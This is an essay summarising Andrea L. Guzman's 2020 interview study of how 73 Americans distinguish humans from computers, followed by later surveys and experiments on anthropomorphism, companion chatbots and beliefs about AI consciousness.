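# Andrea L. Guzman on the ontological boundaries between humans and computers

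## Human-machine communication and the question of what the machine is

Human-machine communication (HMC) is the process in which people and machines make meaning together, with the machine as a communicator and not just a channel between people. The term also refers to the academic field that studies this process. People engage in HMC when they ask a voice assistant for the weather or read a match report written by software. In *Ontological Boundaries Between Humans and Computers and the Implications for Human-Machine Communication* (2020), the communication scholar Andrea L. Guzman examined what people believe they are dealing with in such exchanges. She interviewed 73 US adults and asked them what the difference is between humans and computers.

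Guzman asked how people conceive of the difference in nature between humans and computers, and what that difference implies for how they communicate with machines. The two questions are connected because, according to research on ordinary conversation, people assess whoever they are talking to and adjust their behaviour accordingly. When they talk to another person, they hardly notice assessing that the other party is human too, because it is so obvious. They do not have that common ground with a machine. If beliefs about computers affect whether people will talk to one, or what they expect to hear back, a researcher who records only the behaviour will have trouble explaining it. Guzman advises colleagues in the field to consider adding questions about these beliefs to their studies.

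Guzman came to the subject from journalism. She worked for the Herald-News, an Illinois newspaper, from 2001 to 2007 and joined Northern Illinois University in 2015, according to the Abraham Lincoln Presidential Library. She edited *Human-Machine Communication* (2018), which defined the scope of the field, and was the first chair of the human-machine communication interest group of the International Communication Association, a scholarly society.

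### From channel to communicator

Research on computer-mediated communication developed around technologies such as the telephone and e-mail, which carry words from one person to another. It treated people as communicators and computers as mediators. Lewis and Simon (2022), in *Why Human-Machine Communication Matters for the Study of Journalism and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this division is inadequate for communicative AI, meaning AI that exchanges messages with people or produces messages for them. A chatbot is the other party in a conversation, and news-writing software takes the place of a reporter, although its readers never address it. Human-machine communication covers both cases without claiming that talking with a machine is the same as talking with a person, or that machines have mostly become communicators, which Lewis and Simon explicitly deny.

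In the preface to the 2018 volume, Guzman recalls that scholars at first resisted the idea of machines as communicators, and that the spread of talking devices helped because even people outside the field had by then used one. Her own interest began when she was a doctoral student, with Siri, which Apple released in late 2011. A workshop in San Juan in 2015 drew several dozen people, and the first full conference followed in Fukuoka a year later. Guzman and Lewis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Communication*, then put blurring ontological boundaries on the field's research agenda. These boundaries have since become a central concern. Edwards and Etzrodt (2025), in *Being and becoming in human–machine communication*, describe human-machine communication as a field "centered on communication across ontological boundaries". In *The epistemic power of human–machine communication* (2026),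 they presented communicative machines as straining several historical ways of telling human from machine.

*The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011) defines ontology as concerning "basic categories of being, and ways of distinguishing them". Guzman studies the categories people believe in, whereas philosophers usually want to know what the categories really are. In her sense, an ontological boundary is the line a person draws between what a human is and what a computer is, and a divide is a trait, such as emotion, on which the person bases that line. A person's belief that computers cannot think matters to Guzman even if it is wrong, because the person may act on it. She expects such beliefs to differ between individuals and cultures, and to change as technology does.

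Guzman treats the computer as a subcategory of the machine. She places communicative technologies under the computer, including those that people reach through a phone or a speaker, because they descend from it. She chose "machine" over "technology" for the broadest category because people have defined themselves against machines since antiquity. The category includes much more than talking devices. In *The Messages of Mute Machines* (2016), Guzman had argued that even factory equipment communicates, since production would break down if workers and machines stopped exchanging information.

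Industrial machines took over muscular work, which left the mind as a way to distinguish humans from machines. The line came to be drawn at the computer because computers carried out operations that people had assumed only minds could perform. Artificial intelligence researchers went further and used human abilities, including speech, as their models. Designers gave their products gendered voices and had them address users by name so that the exchange would feel natural. The devices in Guzman's study are therefore products of a long effort to narrow the gap that she asked people to describe.

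### Working out what the other party is

Kerstin Dautenhahn, a researcher on social robots, makes the argument that ties these categories to behaviour. In *Socially Intelligent Agents in Human Primate Culture*, Dautenhahn (2004) considers a customer in a department store who sees a human sales assistant. The customer may wonder who the assistant is, but already knows what the assistant is: a member of the human species. The customer can therefore start the conversation assuming, without checking, that the assistant can speak, can see the goods on the shelf and knows roughly what a shop is for.

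When a robot or a software agent takes over the job, the customer can no longer infer much from the kind of thing it is. It may or may not talk, or understand English. "Does it know what the color blue is?" Dautenhahn asks. Before deciding how to phrase a request, the customer has to form some view of what the thing is. That view guides what the customer says, how simply, and whether it seems worth saying anything. Guzman adds that the human has to do all of this work, without the shared experience that helps people understand each other. Designers often make it harder by mixing human, mechanical and sometimes animal traits in one product. Dautenhahn's own chapter includes a related warning about realism, that "less might be more". A fluent human voice encourages the customer to assume that the machine has a human's other abilities too.

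This reasoning comes from an imagined case, and it fits first meetings best. Someone who has used an assistant every day for years knows that it can talk. Long use does less to settle whether the assistant understands or feels anything, and people can still disagree about that after thousands of exchanges.

A larger difficulty is that people may respond to a machine before they work out what it is. This is roughly the position of Computers Are Social Actors (CASA), a research tradition which holds that people apply human social rules to computers without thinking about it. The standard example is politeness. If a writer asks an acquaintance about the writer's own book, the acquaintance will probably say it was fine, but may give a stranger a cooler answer. Reeves and Nass (1996) found the same pattern with machines. People judged a computer's performance more favourably when that computer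 asked the questions than when a different computer did. They were in effect being polite to the computer, though presumably few of them would have said in an interview that it had feelings.

If CASA is right, what people say about the boundary between humans and computers in an interview study like Guzman's may be a poor guide to how they act. Van der Goot and Etzrodt (2023), in *Disentangling two fundamental paradigms in human-machine communication research*, separate research on how people respond to machines as if they were human from research on how machines prompt people to reflect on what humans and machines are. They recommend that researchers take people's classifications into account when explaining their social responses, which would show how far the responses differ from the classifications.

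The politeness effect also looks less permanent than it once did. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) directly replicated the original study and found that participants no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. Heyselaar suggests that CASA may hold only for emergent technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts that possibility but still expects CASA to apply to chatbots built on large language models, because they are new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer could. That expectation is reasonable, but the failed replication on desktops doesn't test it. If the effect does fade as people become familiar with a technology, their considered beliefs about what the machine is could matter more.

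### When the category does the work

The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine's output is objective and unbiased because a machine made it. Guzman traces it to a 2001 study of online news by S. Shyam Sundar and Clifford Nass (Nass also worked on politeness). People in that study preferred to have a computer pick news stories for them. They thought its choices were more random than a human editor's, and so less biased. Sundar and Nass called this the computer heuristic, and Sundar renamed it the machine heuristic in 2008. Readers who use the shortcut can judge a source credible without examining the stories, because they know a machine chose them and assume that machines take no sides.

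This is compatible with the politeness experiment, because people can respond to computers in more than one way. A person can be courteous to a machine out of habit and still rely on a belief about how machines differ from people when judging whether to trust its selection of news. Guzman's questions concern such beliefs, and in 2020 she noted that it was unclear what traits, beyond objectivity and the like, people associate with computers and bring to their judgements. A later paper, *Machine heuristic* (2024), partly answers this question. Its seven-item scale measures how strongly a person holds the heuristic, and its analysis identified six sets of labels that people attach to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. At least two of these are negative, so people who know that a machine produced something will not necessarily judge it more favourably.

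All of this assumes that people classify a communicative machine as a machine. Autumn P. Edwards, a communication scholar at Western Michigan University, had reason to doubt this. Edwards had watched people interact with a humanoid robot, and some treated it like another person, some much like a pet, and others like a computer. Edwards thought they might be likening the robot to whichever familiar kind of thing seemed closest.

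For a chapter in the 2018 volume, Edwards asked people which two of a human, a chimpanzee and a robot belonged together. Guzman reports that people thought humans and animals were more like each other than either was like the robot, because humans and animals came about through biology or divine creation, whereas people built the robot. Edwards also asked whether it was wrong for vandals to destroy hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot. How people classified robots was related to how they judged the act.

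The reason people gave for their pairing is more telling than the pairing itself. A talking robot shares speech with humans and a chimpanzee does not, so a communication researcher might have expected speech to count for a lot, but people gave more weight to where the thing came from. Still, the task limits what their answers can show. People had to pair two of three items, and a different third item might have produced a different pairing. The robot also suggests a body, which Siri and news-writing software lack. Guzman's open question about humans and computers let people name as many differences as they liked.

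### Five divides in the AI literature

Before turning to her interviews, Guzman collected the main divides that scholars had already discussed in connection with artificial intelligence. She found five.

- Origin: humans make computers, while humans themselves are a product of evolution or, on a religious view, the creation of a higher power and the only beings with a soul.
- Autonomy: a computer carries out what its programmers specified, while a human acts of their own volition and has a sense of self.
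- Emotion: humans feel and express emotion and computers do not, which counts in the computer's favour for those who think that feeling clouds judgement.
- Intelligence: humans have minds, and scholars dispute whether a machine could ever have one, as well as what intelligence is.
- Communication: Aristotle and Descartes thought it a defining human trait, but AI researchers let either a human or a machine send and receive information, so that the divide now lies in how each communicates.

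Technical advances affect some of these distinctions more than others. Improving a computer's performance won't change the fact that people built it, but a system that seems to sympathise, or that reasons well, directly challenges the distinctions people draw based on emotion and intelligence. AI researchers also disputed the value of emotion. Marvin Minsky and Joseph Weizenbaum, two of the field's best-known early figures, both contested the view that feeling is the opposite of sound reasoning.

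Guzman did not assume that the public would draw the same lines. The list reflects the concerns of one field, and much of it goes back to books from the 1970s and 1980s. A 2019 study had also found that researchers' and the public's definitions of social robots only partly overlap. Guzman therefore developed her categories from her interviewees' own words and compared them with the literature before settling on six main divides.

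## How 73 interviewees separated humans from computers

The interviews came from two larger projects in which Guzman studied AI that has no body. The first, which she wrote up in 2015, dealt with voice assistants on phones, such as Siri. The second, which began in 2018 and was still running when she published, dealt with software that writes news stories, such as Automated Insights' Wordsmith. She used 46 of the 64 interviews from the voice-assistant project and 27 of the 29 from the news project. The others had not touched on the nature of people and computers.

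Guzman recruited and interviewed people in libraries, transit stations and other public places in one large Midwestern city. She chose them deliberately rather than at random, for instance to include both users and non-users of a technology. They were 18 to 76 years old, with an average age of just under 38. About 59% were women and 56% were White. Two thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, and two thirds lived in urban areas.

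Each interview loosely followed a list of questions and changed course with the participant's answers. The 2020 study focuses on answers to one question, "What is the difference between humans and computers?" Guzman first labelled each answer with a phrase in the participant's own words. She then grouped answers that expressed the same view, merged the data from the two projects and looked for patterns across the combined answers. She judged that she had enough material once the answers became repetitive. She reports no second coder, so the categories are one researcher's reading, although she quotes enough answers for readers to check some of her groupings.

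### The six divides

| Divide | Share of participants | The difference as participants described it | In the AI literature Guzman reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 44% | Humans and computers learn, know and decide differently | Yes |
| Emotion | 44% | Humans feel and computers do not | Yes |
| Autonomy | 26% | Humans have free will and computers follow their programming | Yes |
| Origin | 18% | People make computers | Yes |
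| Tool and tool user | 14% | Computers exist for people to use | No |
| Inherent flaws | 12% | Humans make more mistakes and work less efficiently | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because over half of the participants named at least two differences. They include only the differences people mentioned, so someone who talked only about intelligence may well have agreed, if asked, that computers cannot feel. Guzman offers the figures as a rough indication of how common each answer was. The smallest represents about nine of the 73 participants.

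Some participants said that only people have intelligence. Most thought that both people and computers have it, to different degrees or in different forms, but they disagreed about which has more. Carol thought human brains were smarter, because people had been storing and passing on knowledge since the species began and had then built computers to help. Nicki thought computers had "a bigger brain" and made fewer errors. Eleanor said computers could find and retain information much faster than she could, "but a computer can't say, 'Does this make sense?'"

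Emotion was an equally common answer. Rachel said the difference was "definitely emotions" and mentioned compassion and empathy. Participants who agreed that computers have no feelings disagreed about whether this makes computers worse at making decisions. Amy trusted machines with hard decisions because humans are "emotional and weird and kind of unpredictable". Devon, who had a background in neuroscience, brought up the biblical story in which King Solomon proposes to cut a baby in half to settle which of two women is its mother. Devon said a computer would think like that, whereas people would be horrified.

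Talula explained autonomy by saying that humans think for themselves while machines "are programmed to think a certain way". Jeremy cited origin, saying that humans make computers. Most people who gave this answer did not say where humans come from, apparently because having a human maker was enough to put computers in a different class.

Only the tool divide and the flaws divide were missing from the AI literature Guzman had reviewed. The tool divide is close to the origin divide, but it concerns what computers are for. Niel described them as machines that humans developed "to serve humans and other functions". The idea that tool use distinguishes humans is more than a century old, so its absence reflects Guzman's choice of literature more than any novelty in the interviewees' answers.

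The flaws divide is odder because it defines humans by their failings. Trisha said that people "make mistakes and do things inefficiently". Jaheim thought computers could be more honest, since they do what someone tells them to, while people "cut corners". Guzman put answers in this category only if the participant gave human failings as the main difference. She does not know why some people did so, but noticed that they were talking at least partly about tasks and work. Critics of industrial technology have argued that people come to look inferior when machines set the standard of performance. That would fit Trisha's and Jaheim's words, but Guzman had not set out to study attitudes to work and leaves the explanation for later research.

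Consciousness, creativity, the soul, mortality and mobility each appeared in less than 3% of responses. No interviewee cited communication, which the AI literature treats as a divide between humans and computers. Guzman thinks this is most likely because both projects were about technologies that communicate.

### How one divide supports another

Participants often gave one difference as the reason for another. They most often started from origin, reasoning that because people make and program computers, a computer does only what its program specifies and so has no will of its own. Dolores said that a computer "has to be told every single thing to do" and cannot notice that something has failed and try another way. Curtis reached the same conclusion by describing the computer as a tool, which is "told what to do, and it does it". Janet extended the argument to emotion, saying that a computer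 has none because, in the end, a human programmed it.

Interviewees could draw different conclusions from the fact that people build computers. Fatimah concluded that people must be smarter, while Brenda concluded that computers "may go farther than human beings because they never get tired".

The later steps are also less secure than the first. Dolores's claim that a programmed machine cannot try something else concerns performance, so a machine's behavior could prove it wrong. She might then decide that computers have some autonomy, or keep her conclusion and find another reason for it. Guzman asks for more research on whether people regularly base some divides on others, and whether some have more influence on how people interpret technology.

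### From belief to choice

To find out what these beliefs imply for communication, Guzman compared participants' answers with what they said elsewhere in the interview about using or judging a technology. For some, the belief affected whether they would talk to a machine. Dolores avoided Siri and similar products because she thought computers were "not smart enough" for conversation and could not handle messages outside their programming. Rachel preferred talking to people because people have feelings. Her remark is weaker evidence than Dolores's because she described a general preference rather than a decision to avoid a particular device.

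Nicki, an avid Siri user, considered computers more knowledgeable than people, so she had turned to Siri for information instead of asking a person. Even when she asked a person, she would use Siri "to verify" the answer. Tony thought of computers as programmed tools, so he expected news-writing software to assemble whatever its programmers had provided. He said a human journalist would also bring experience, background and a personal style.

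Curtis gave the fullest account of how a belief about autonomy shaped the choice between asking a computer and asking a person. He held that a computer does what it is told, whereas he could feel one way about something, hear another point of view and change his mind. He was happy to use the computer for "certain things", but if he wanted to know how to feel about something, or how to teach a lesson, he would rather listen to a teacher with 20 years of experience. Advice on teaching has to be weighed and adapted, and he thought humans had a "gray area" that let them take one part of a suggestion and leave another. A computer would give him only what it had been told to give.

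The example has other possible explanations, though. Curtis was a teacher himself, and Guzman suggests that he may have been drawn to someone like himself as well as put off by a machine that was not. He also specified a teacher with 20 years of classroom experience. He might have passed over a new teacher for the same reason he passed over the computer, in which case experience mattered to him as much as humanity did. Guzman treats beliefs about the boundary as one of many influences on how people communicate with machines.

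### Siri's jokes

Guzman also argues that the boundaries are blurring as technology takes on more human qualities. Her main example is Rosa, who told Siri jokes and sometimes got a response. Rosa thought this was "kind of like bridging the line between technology and human emotions". Rosa explained that people expect a phone to be robotic and logical, so joking with one felt "kind of weird", though not unpleasant, and Rosa enjoyed using Siri. Guzman connects this feeling with research on expectancy violations, which occur when a communication partner behaves in a way people don't expect from that kind of partner.

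Brad interpreted the same sort of behaviour differently. He thought a device conveys only "perceived emotion". Another participant, Andrew, said that designers could give technology "pseudo-empathy" but not genuine empathy. On this reading, Siri's jokes don't change the boundary between humans and computers, because a device can display emotion without having it.

Like Brad, Rosa thought that Siri lacked understanding. When Guzman asked how people differ from computers, Rosa suggested the ability to interpret sarcasm and humour, and said that some remarks to Siri "wouldn't register". Rosa and Brad disagreed about whether expressing emotion matters without understanding. Rosa no longer saw expression as a distinctly human trait but still saw understanding as one, so the divide had moved and narrowed but not disappeared. "Blurring" is a fair word for this if it means that people no longer agree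 on where emotion begins, but it is too strong if it means that participants could no longer tell Siri from a person.

### Testing the inferences

The claim that boundaries are *becoming* blurred describes a change over time, but Guzman collected only one account from each participant. Her two projects began years apart, but she merged their data. Comparing the projects would not have isolated a change in belief either, because they concerned different technologies. Guzman writes that interactions with Siri caused some people to reassess how far emotion is a human trait. Rosa's interview makes that plausible, but it does not record what Rosa believed before using Siri. Experiments that measure beliefs before and after contact with a machine are better suited to the question.

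The evidence on behaviour has a different weakness, because Guzman drew it only from participants whose judgements or actions were consistent with their answers about humans and computers. Someone who said computers were too limited for conversation but chatted with Siri every evening would not have been among her examples, and she doesn't say how many such people there were. Her cases show that some people explain their choices by referring to the boundary, but not how often belief and behaviour agree.

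Guzman also relied on participants' accounts of their behaviour rather than observing it. *Talk Is Cheap*, an article on research methods, calls the mistake of inferring behaviour from such accounts the "attitudinal fallacy". Even when participants describe their behaviour accurately, it may have shaped their views of computers rather than resulted from them. Nicki may use Siri because she thinks computers know more than people, or she may have come to think so because Siri kept giving her useful answers.

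Guzman acknowledges several limits to her study. Her participants were highly educated, mostly urban Americans, and she wants researchers to study other populations and compare groups. She found no demographic pattern, but with so few people in most categories she could easily have missed one. Her focus on software without a body may have made some divides more prominent and hidden others. Mobility, for example, might matter more to people thinking about a robot. She also leaves open which divides apply to all machines and which apply only to particular devices.

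When they were interviewed, participants were thinking of Siri in its first years and of early programs for writing news. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes how AI agents can now do multi-step work, such as researching a memo or reviewing a folder of contracts, on their own for long periods while testing their results. Dolores had said computers lack almost exactly this ability. Her answer is still good evidence of how a person reasoned about the computers she knew, but the share of people who would give it today could be quite different.

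### Bounded personhood

*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, covers people who know conversational AI far better than most of Guzman's participants could have. The researchers surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika, an app its makers market as a companion. All of them had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The researchers also interviewed 15 users of each.

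In a pattern called bounded personhood, people become deeply attached to a chatbot but hesitate to grant that it has "real" human qualities. A 52-year-old man who described himself as married to his Replika said that she was "like a person but better", but he was "not ready" to believe that she truly had thoughts and emotions. However, about half of the Replika users interviewed did attribute genuine humanlike qualities to the chatbot. In the survey, 27.7% of Replika users and 8.9% of ChatGPT users believed that some AI is already sentient, meaning that it can have good and bad experiences.

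ChatGPT users had a milder version of the same conflict. One admitted to "automatically treating ChatGPT as a person" although he knew it was AI. Another saw it as "something in-between" a tool and a human. A third doubted that ChatGPT was alive, yet would hesitate to delete the app because it would feel like "killing it". Guzman's method of selecting examples would have excluded the third user, because his behaviour does not follow from his stated belief.

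Most of the users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed said that the exchange felt real while it lasted, and that they concluded it could not be real only when they stopped to think about what the chatbot was. People in the 2020 interviews also had to stop and think when they were asked about the difference between humans and computers. Their answers may therefore reflect what they believe when they think about it, and not the belief that guides them during a conversation.

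Dolores and Janet had cited programming to show what computers lack. A 40-year-old Replika user cited it to excuse her chatbot, which had once produced a description of sexualised violence that gave her nightmares. She separated the companion from its program, explaining that when a Replika says something hurtful, "this is not them", because it comes from "programming they don't control". In *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), by contrast, many participants had little idea how their AI companion generated its replies and found it hard to tell authentic behaviour from programmed behaviour. They went back and forth between treating it as a partner and as "just a machine".

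Neither the companion studies nor Guzman's can show that attitudes have shifted since 2020. Manoli and colleagues recruited heavy users, and their results also cover a single period, so any contrast with Guzman's participants could come from differences in the people, the products or the year. Their interviews do suggest that people may hold on to the boundary partly because it is useful to them, a motive Guzman's question was not designed to reveal. Some users were ashamed of their attachment, and denying that the chatbot was a person brought them closer to what others considered normal. It also let them keep control. One woman erased a painful conversation from her Replika's memory after what she experienced as a breakup, and another user wanted to preserve the "right to turn Replika off".

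## Surveys and experiments on whether AI moves the boundary

Guzman's interviews could not show whether the boundary is blurring over time. Researchers have since run repeated surveys and controlled experiments that bear on the question, but their results seem to conflict. Some found that people drew the boundary more firmly after encountering AI, while others found that people drew it less firmly.

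The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Some asked which traits people grant to AI, such as whether ChatGPT can feel pain. Others asked which traits people think only humans have, or which traits they consider essential to being human. A person's answers to these questions can change independently. Someone who learns that a program reasons well may stop thinking of logic as uniquely human but still consider it essential to being human. The same person may start to consider love more essential because machines lack it, in which case the boundary would weaken on one measure and strengthen on another.

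### Thing, person or something between

For *Voice-Based Agents as Personified Things* (Etzrodt and Engesser, 2021), Etzrodt and Engesser surveyed 853 students at a German university in late 2018 and repeated the survey with 435 staff. They asked each participant whether Alexa or the Google Assistant was more like a thing or more like a person to them. Participants clicked on four set questions and watched short recordings of the assistant's real answers, rather than talking to it themselves. They then marked a scale from 1 (thing) to 101 (person).

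| Rating | Category | Students | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thing | 31.0% | 32.7% |
| 2–33 | Modified thing | 49.4% | 48.3% |
| 34–66 | Hybrid | 17.4% | 15.6% |
| 67–100 | Modified person | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 101 | Person | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The categories follow the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how people make sense of unfamiliar objects, either by fitting them into a category they already have or by adjusting the category. Etzrodt and Engesser took a rating at either end of the scale as a sign that the person had kept the category unchanged, and any rating in between as a sign that the person had adjusted it. They concluded that most people see voice assistants as "personified things".

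That conclusion depends heavily on where they set the cutoff. A participant who marked 2 out of 101, perhaps by accident, counts as having modified the category "thing". The typical rating was only about 14 for the Google Assistant and 16 for Alexa. A safer conclusion is that four in five students put the assistant in the bottom third of the scale and about one in six put it near the middle. Theorists disagree about whether that middle group is using a new category. Participants were also less certain of their answers the further their ratings were from "thing".

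Students who owned an Alexa device rated the assistant slightly more like a person, which might suggest that regular contact weakens the boundary between humans and computers. The staff survey did not confirm this, however, and people who already think of Alexa as someone may be more likely to buy a device.

A single scale from thing to person also hides differences between traits. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports separate ratings of agency (the capacity to act) and experience (the capacity to feel). Participants placed AI systems between inanimate objects and ants on agency. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, yet rated a self-driving Tesla as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. Guzman's interviewees named emotion and intelligence equally often, but these ratings suggest that people draw the line more sharply at feeling.

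### A year of metaphors

Both of those surveys provide only a snapshot. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, looked for a trend by asking roughly 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like". They collected 12 months of answers between May 2023 and August 2024, and sorted most of the nearly 12,000 usable metaphors into 20 groups. Over that period, comparisons to a friend, a teacher or an assistant became more common, while comparisons to a computer or a search engine became less so.

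The share of metaphors that portrayed AI as humanlike rose by 34%. The researchers scored the metaphors by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as humanlike on this test, but someone who writes a metaphor like that may not be attributing much humanness to AI. One participant compared AI to a professor "because it always has the answer", which credits it only with knowledge. Another compared it to a genius friend "who doesn't have a high emotional capacity", using a human metaphor while still distinguishing AI from people by emotion.

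The new metaphors were still fairly rare. Friends made up 2% of all answers and teachers 3%, compared with 10% for tools. Cheng and colleagues surveyed different people each month and did not control respondents' contact with AI, so the trend could come from using chatbots, from better chatbots or from news coverage. Whatever the cause, the way Americans described AI changed in little more than a year.

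### Reading about AI and reading its output

News about AI can make people draw the boundary more firmly. Santoro and Monin reported five studies with 5,111 participants in *The AI Effect* (2023). Their interest began when a program was beating the world's best Go players. People who discussed such milestones often sounded defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do.

The researchers drew up a list of 20 human attributes. They classed ten as shared with AI, including using logic, using language and communicating, and ten as distinctive to humans, including having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. In the main test, which Simmons (2023) describes in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI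 gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes. In another experiment, telling participants that AI was improving had the same effect.

Santoro and Monin explain this with social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with other groups. They had also expected readers to downgrade the attributes that AI shares, such as logic, but readers still considered them just as essential to being human.

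The AI Effect concerns what people consider essential to being human, whereas Guzman asked about the difference between humans and computers, which is closer to asking what is unique to humans. Her interviewees might have given the same answers after reading about AI but attached more importance to some of them. Participants in the test also gave their ratings straight after reading a short text, and none of them talked to an AI system during it. Santoro and Monin leave open whether people will get used to AI advances or keep finding new distinctions. Their list of distinctive attributes may not last, since it includes having a personality, and the students who watched Alexa and the Google Assistant had already applied an average of 16 out of 25 personality descriptions to them.

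The effect can go the other way when people read what a chatbot has written. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked participants to rate how unique agency and experience are to humans, before and after seeing responses from a large language model. Afterwards participants considered both less unique to humans, but they rated their own agency and experience more highly. In a 2023 preprint, Jacobs and colleagues reported that brief exposure to ChatGPT also led people to attribute more mind to it.

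This result is compatible with the AI Effect because a person can come to see feeling as less exclusive to humans but more important to being human. But holding both views may become difficult. People in Santoro and Monin's studies put more weight on love and happiness because machines seemed to lack them, and that reason weakens as people attribute more feeling to machines.

### When people look less human

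The boundary can also shift when people come to seem less human. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, proposed that when people see a humanlike mind in a machine, humans and machines look more alike to them in general, so machines seem more human and people slightly less so. Participants in their five main studies watched videos or read descriptions of robots and AI programs but did not converse with any.

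In one experiment, 280 people read one of two versions of an article about AI. One version ended with a passage about AI that understands emotions and responds with empathy, and the other with a passage about AI's lack of real feeling. Participants then placed AI agents and an average person on the same scale, from 0 for an object with no intelligence to 100 for a mature human being. Those who read about empathetic AI put AI at 41 and the average person at 78. The other group put AI at 27 and the average person at 83. The gap was about 20 points smaller in the first group, mostly because that group placed AI higher.

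This experiment had no neutral article for comparison, so the passage about AI's lack of feeling may have raised people's view of humans, rather than the empathetic passage lowering it. A separate experiment with 651 people makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. Participants read about an AI therapist that seemed to respond to feelings, an AI program for medical diagnosis or, as a neutral case, a program that summarises survey answers. Those who read about the therapist then saw people in general as less human than those who read about the survey program did. The difference was small, at 3.12 against 2.86 on a seven-point scale. The diagnosis program had no such effect, although participants credited it with more agency than the survey program.

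Kim and McGill also found a case in which the effect reversed. They showed 451 people a video of a humanoid robot either dancing, which made it seem to have more of a mind, or doing parkour. When the accompanying description gave the robot ordinary abilities, people who had watched it dance saw humans as less human than those who had watched the parkour did. When the description added X-ray, infrared and thermal vision, they saw humans as more human. Kim and McGill argue that such abilities make it obvious that the robot belongs to a different category, so people contrast themselves with it.

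The shift in perception had some practical consequences. In another study, participants read about a virtual assistant for customer service and could then donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of the company's human staff. About half donated when the description emphasised the assistant's ability to summarise a customer's details, compared with 37% when it emphasised the assistant's sensitivity to emotion.

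### Four weeks of conversation

In most of these experiments, people responded to a portrayal of AI. *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions* reports that participants attributed more mental capacities to language models after watching short videos that presented the models as companions. People who use a chatbot can also judge it by its behaviour. To isolate the effect of behaviour, researchers have to let people talk to chatbots that behave differently.

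*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments with UK adults. In the larger one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 different people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

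All participants talked to the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers varied how strongly it sought a relationship with the user by applying a steering vector, a set of numbers, to the model's internal activations during each conversation. Adding the vector made the model warm, humorous, and more likely to display emotion or claim experiences of its own. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers used five settings from −1 to +1, with the model's normal behaviour at 0. They preferred this method to written instructions because participants could not easily talk the model out of its assigned manner.

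They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and gave half the participants a chatbot with memory of earlier conversations. Their main results compare people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot (either positive setting) with people who had a relationship-avoiding one (either negative setting).

Each week participants rated their chatbot from 0 ("more like a tool") to 100 ("more like a friend"). People with a relationship-seeking chatbot rated it 14.5 points closer to a friend. This pattern did not change significantly over the four weeks, which suggests that people had formed their view within the first week. Talking about emotional matters raised the ratings by 5.7 points, and giving the chatbot a memory raised them by 3.0 points. On average, participants still saw their chatbot as more of a tool.

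At the end of the month, participants rated how conscious AI assistants in general *seem* during an interaction, and the relationship-seeking group's ratings were 11.0 points higher. Participants also answered five questions about whether AI really *is* conscious, has emotions, is aware of its own existence, feels pain or upset at insults, and feels pleased when thanked. The relationship-seeking group scored 4.9 points higher on these five combined, although most participants still believed that AI is not truly conscious.

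The effect on how conscious AI seems was thus more than twice as large as the effect on what people believe it is. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3. A person can evidently find an AI assistant lifelike without concluding that it feels anything, much as Brad did in Guzman's interviews. Still, the smaller effect matters more for the ontological boundary, because it concerns what people think AI is.

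After a single session, the difference in belief that AI is conscious was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated interactions before they generalise from one chatbot to AI as a whole. That is plausible, but the single-session group answered these questions a month after their conversation, so a brief effect could have faded. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to one session or four weeks.

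Random assignment gives good reason to attribute the 4.9-point difference to the chatbots' behaviour. But participants answered the consciousness questions only at the end, so the experiment cannot show how anyone's beliefs changed. The warm chatbots may have raised belief in AI consciousness, the cold ones may have lowered it, or both. It is also unclear which part of the behaviour mattered. A relationship-seeking chatbot sometimes claimed to have lived through things, and some participants may have believed these claims.

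The warm and cold chatbots also differ more than the chatbots most users choose between. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a setting of about 0.28, which is on the relationship-seeking side. Moving from an ordinary chatbot to a warmer one would therefore probably produce a shift smaller than 14.5 points. Ratings of the chatbot as a friend peaked at the moderate setting of 0.5, whereas belief that AI is conscious rose linearly across the settings.

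### Who anthropomorphises a chatbot

People differ in how much mind and human likeness they attribute to the same chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to talk with Replika for at least ten minutes a day or to play word games such as Wordle each day. The study lasted 21 days, and 155 people finished. On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated Replika or the games on 22 items covering experience, consciousness, agency and human likeness.

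Participants who said on the first day that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to anthropomorphised Replika more (correlation 0.40). Loneliness made practically no difference. People also anthropomorphised Replika more if they already believed that AI has agency. Prior beliefs about machines therefore seem to influence how people interpret a conversation with one, which is the direction of influence that Guzman emphasised.

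The word-game players anthropomorphised the games too, and attributed mental states to them. Few people can seriously believe that a crossword is conscious, so some of the scores for Replika may also reflect people answering such questions loosely.

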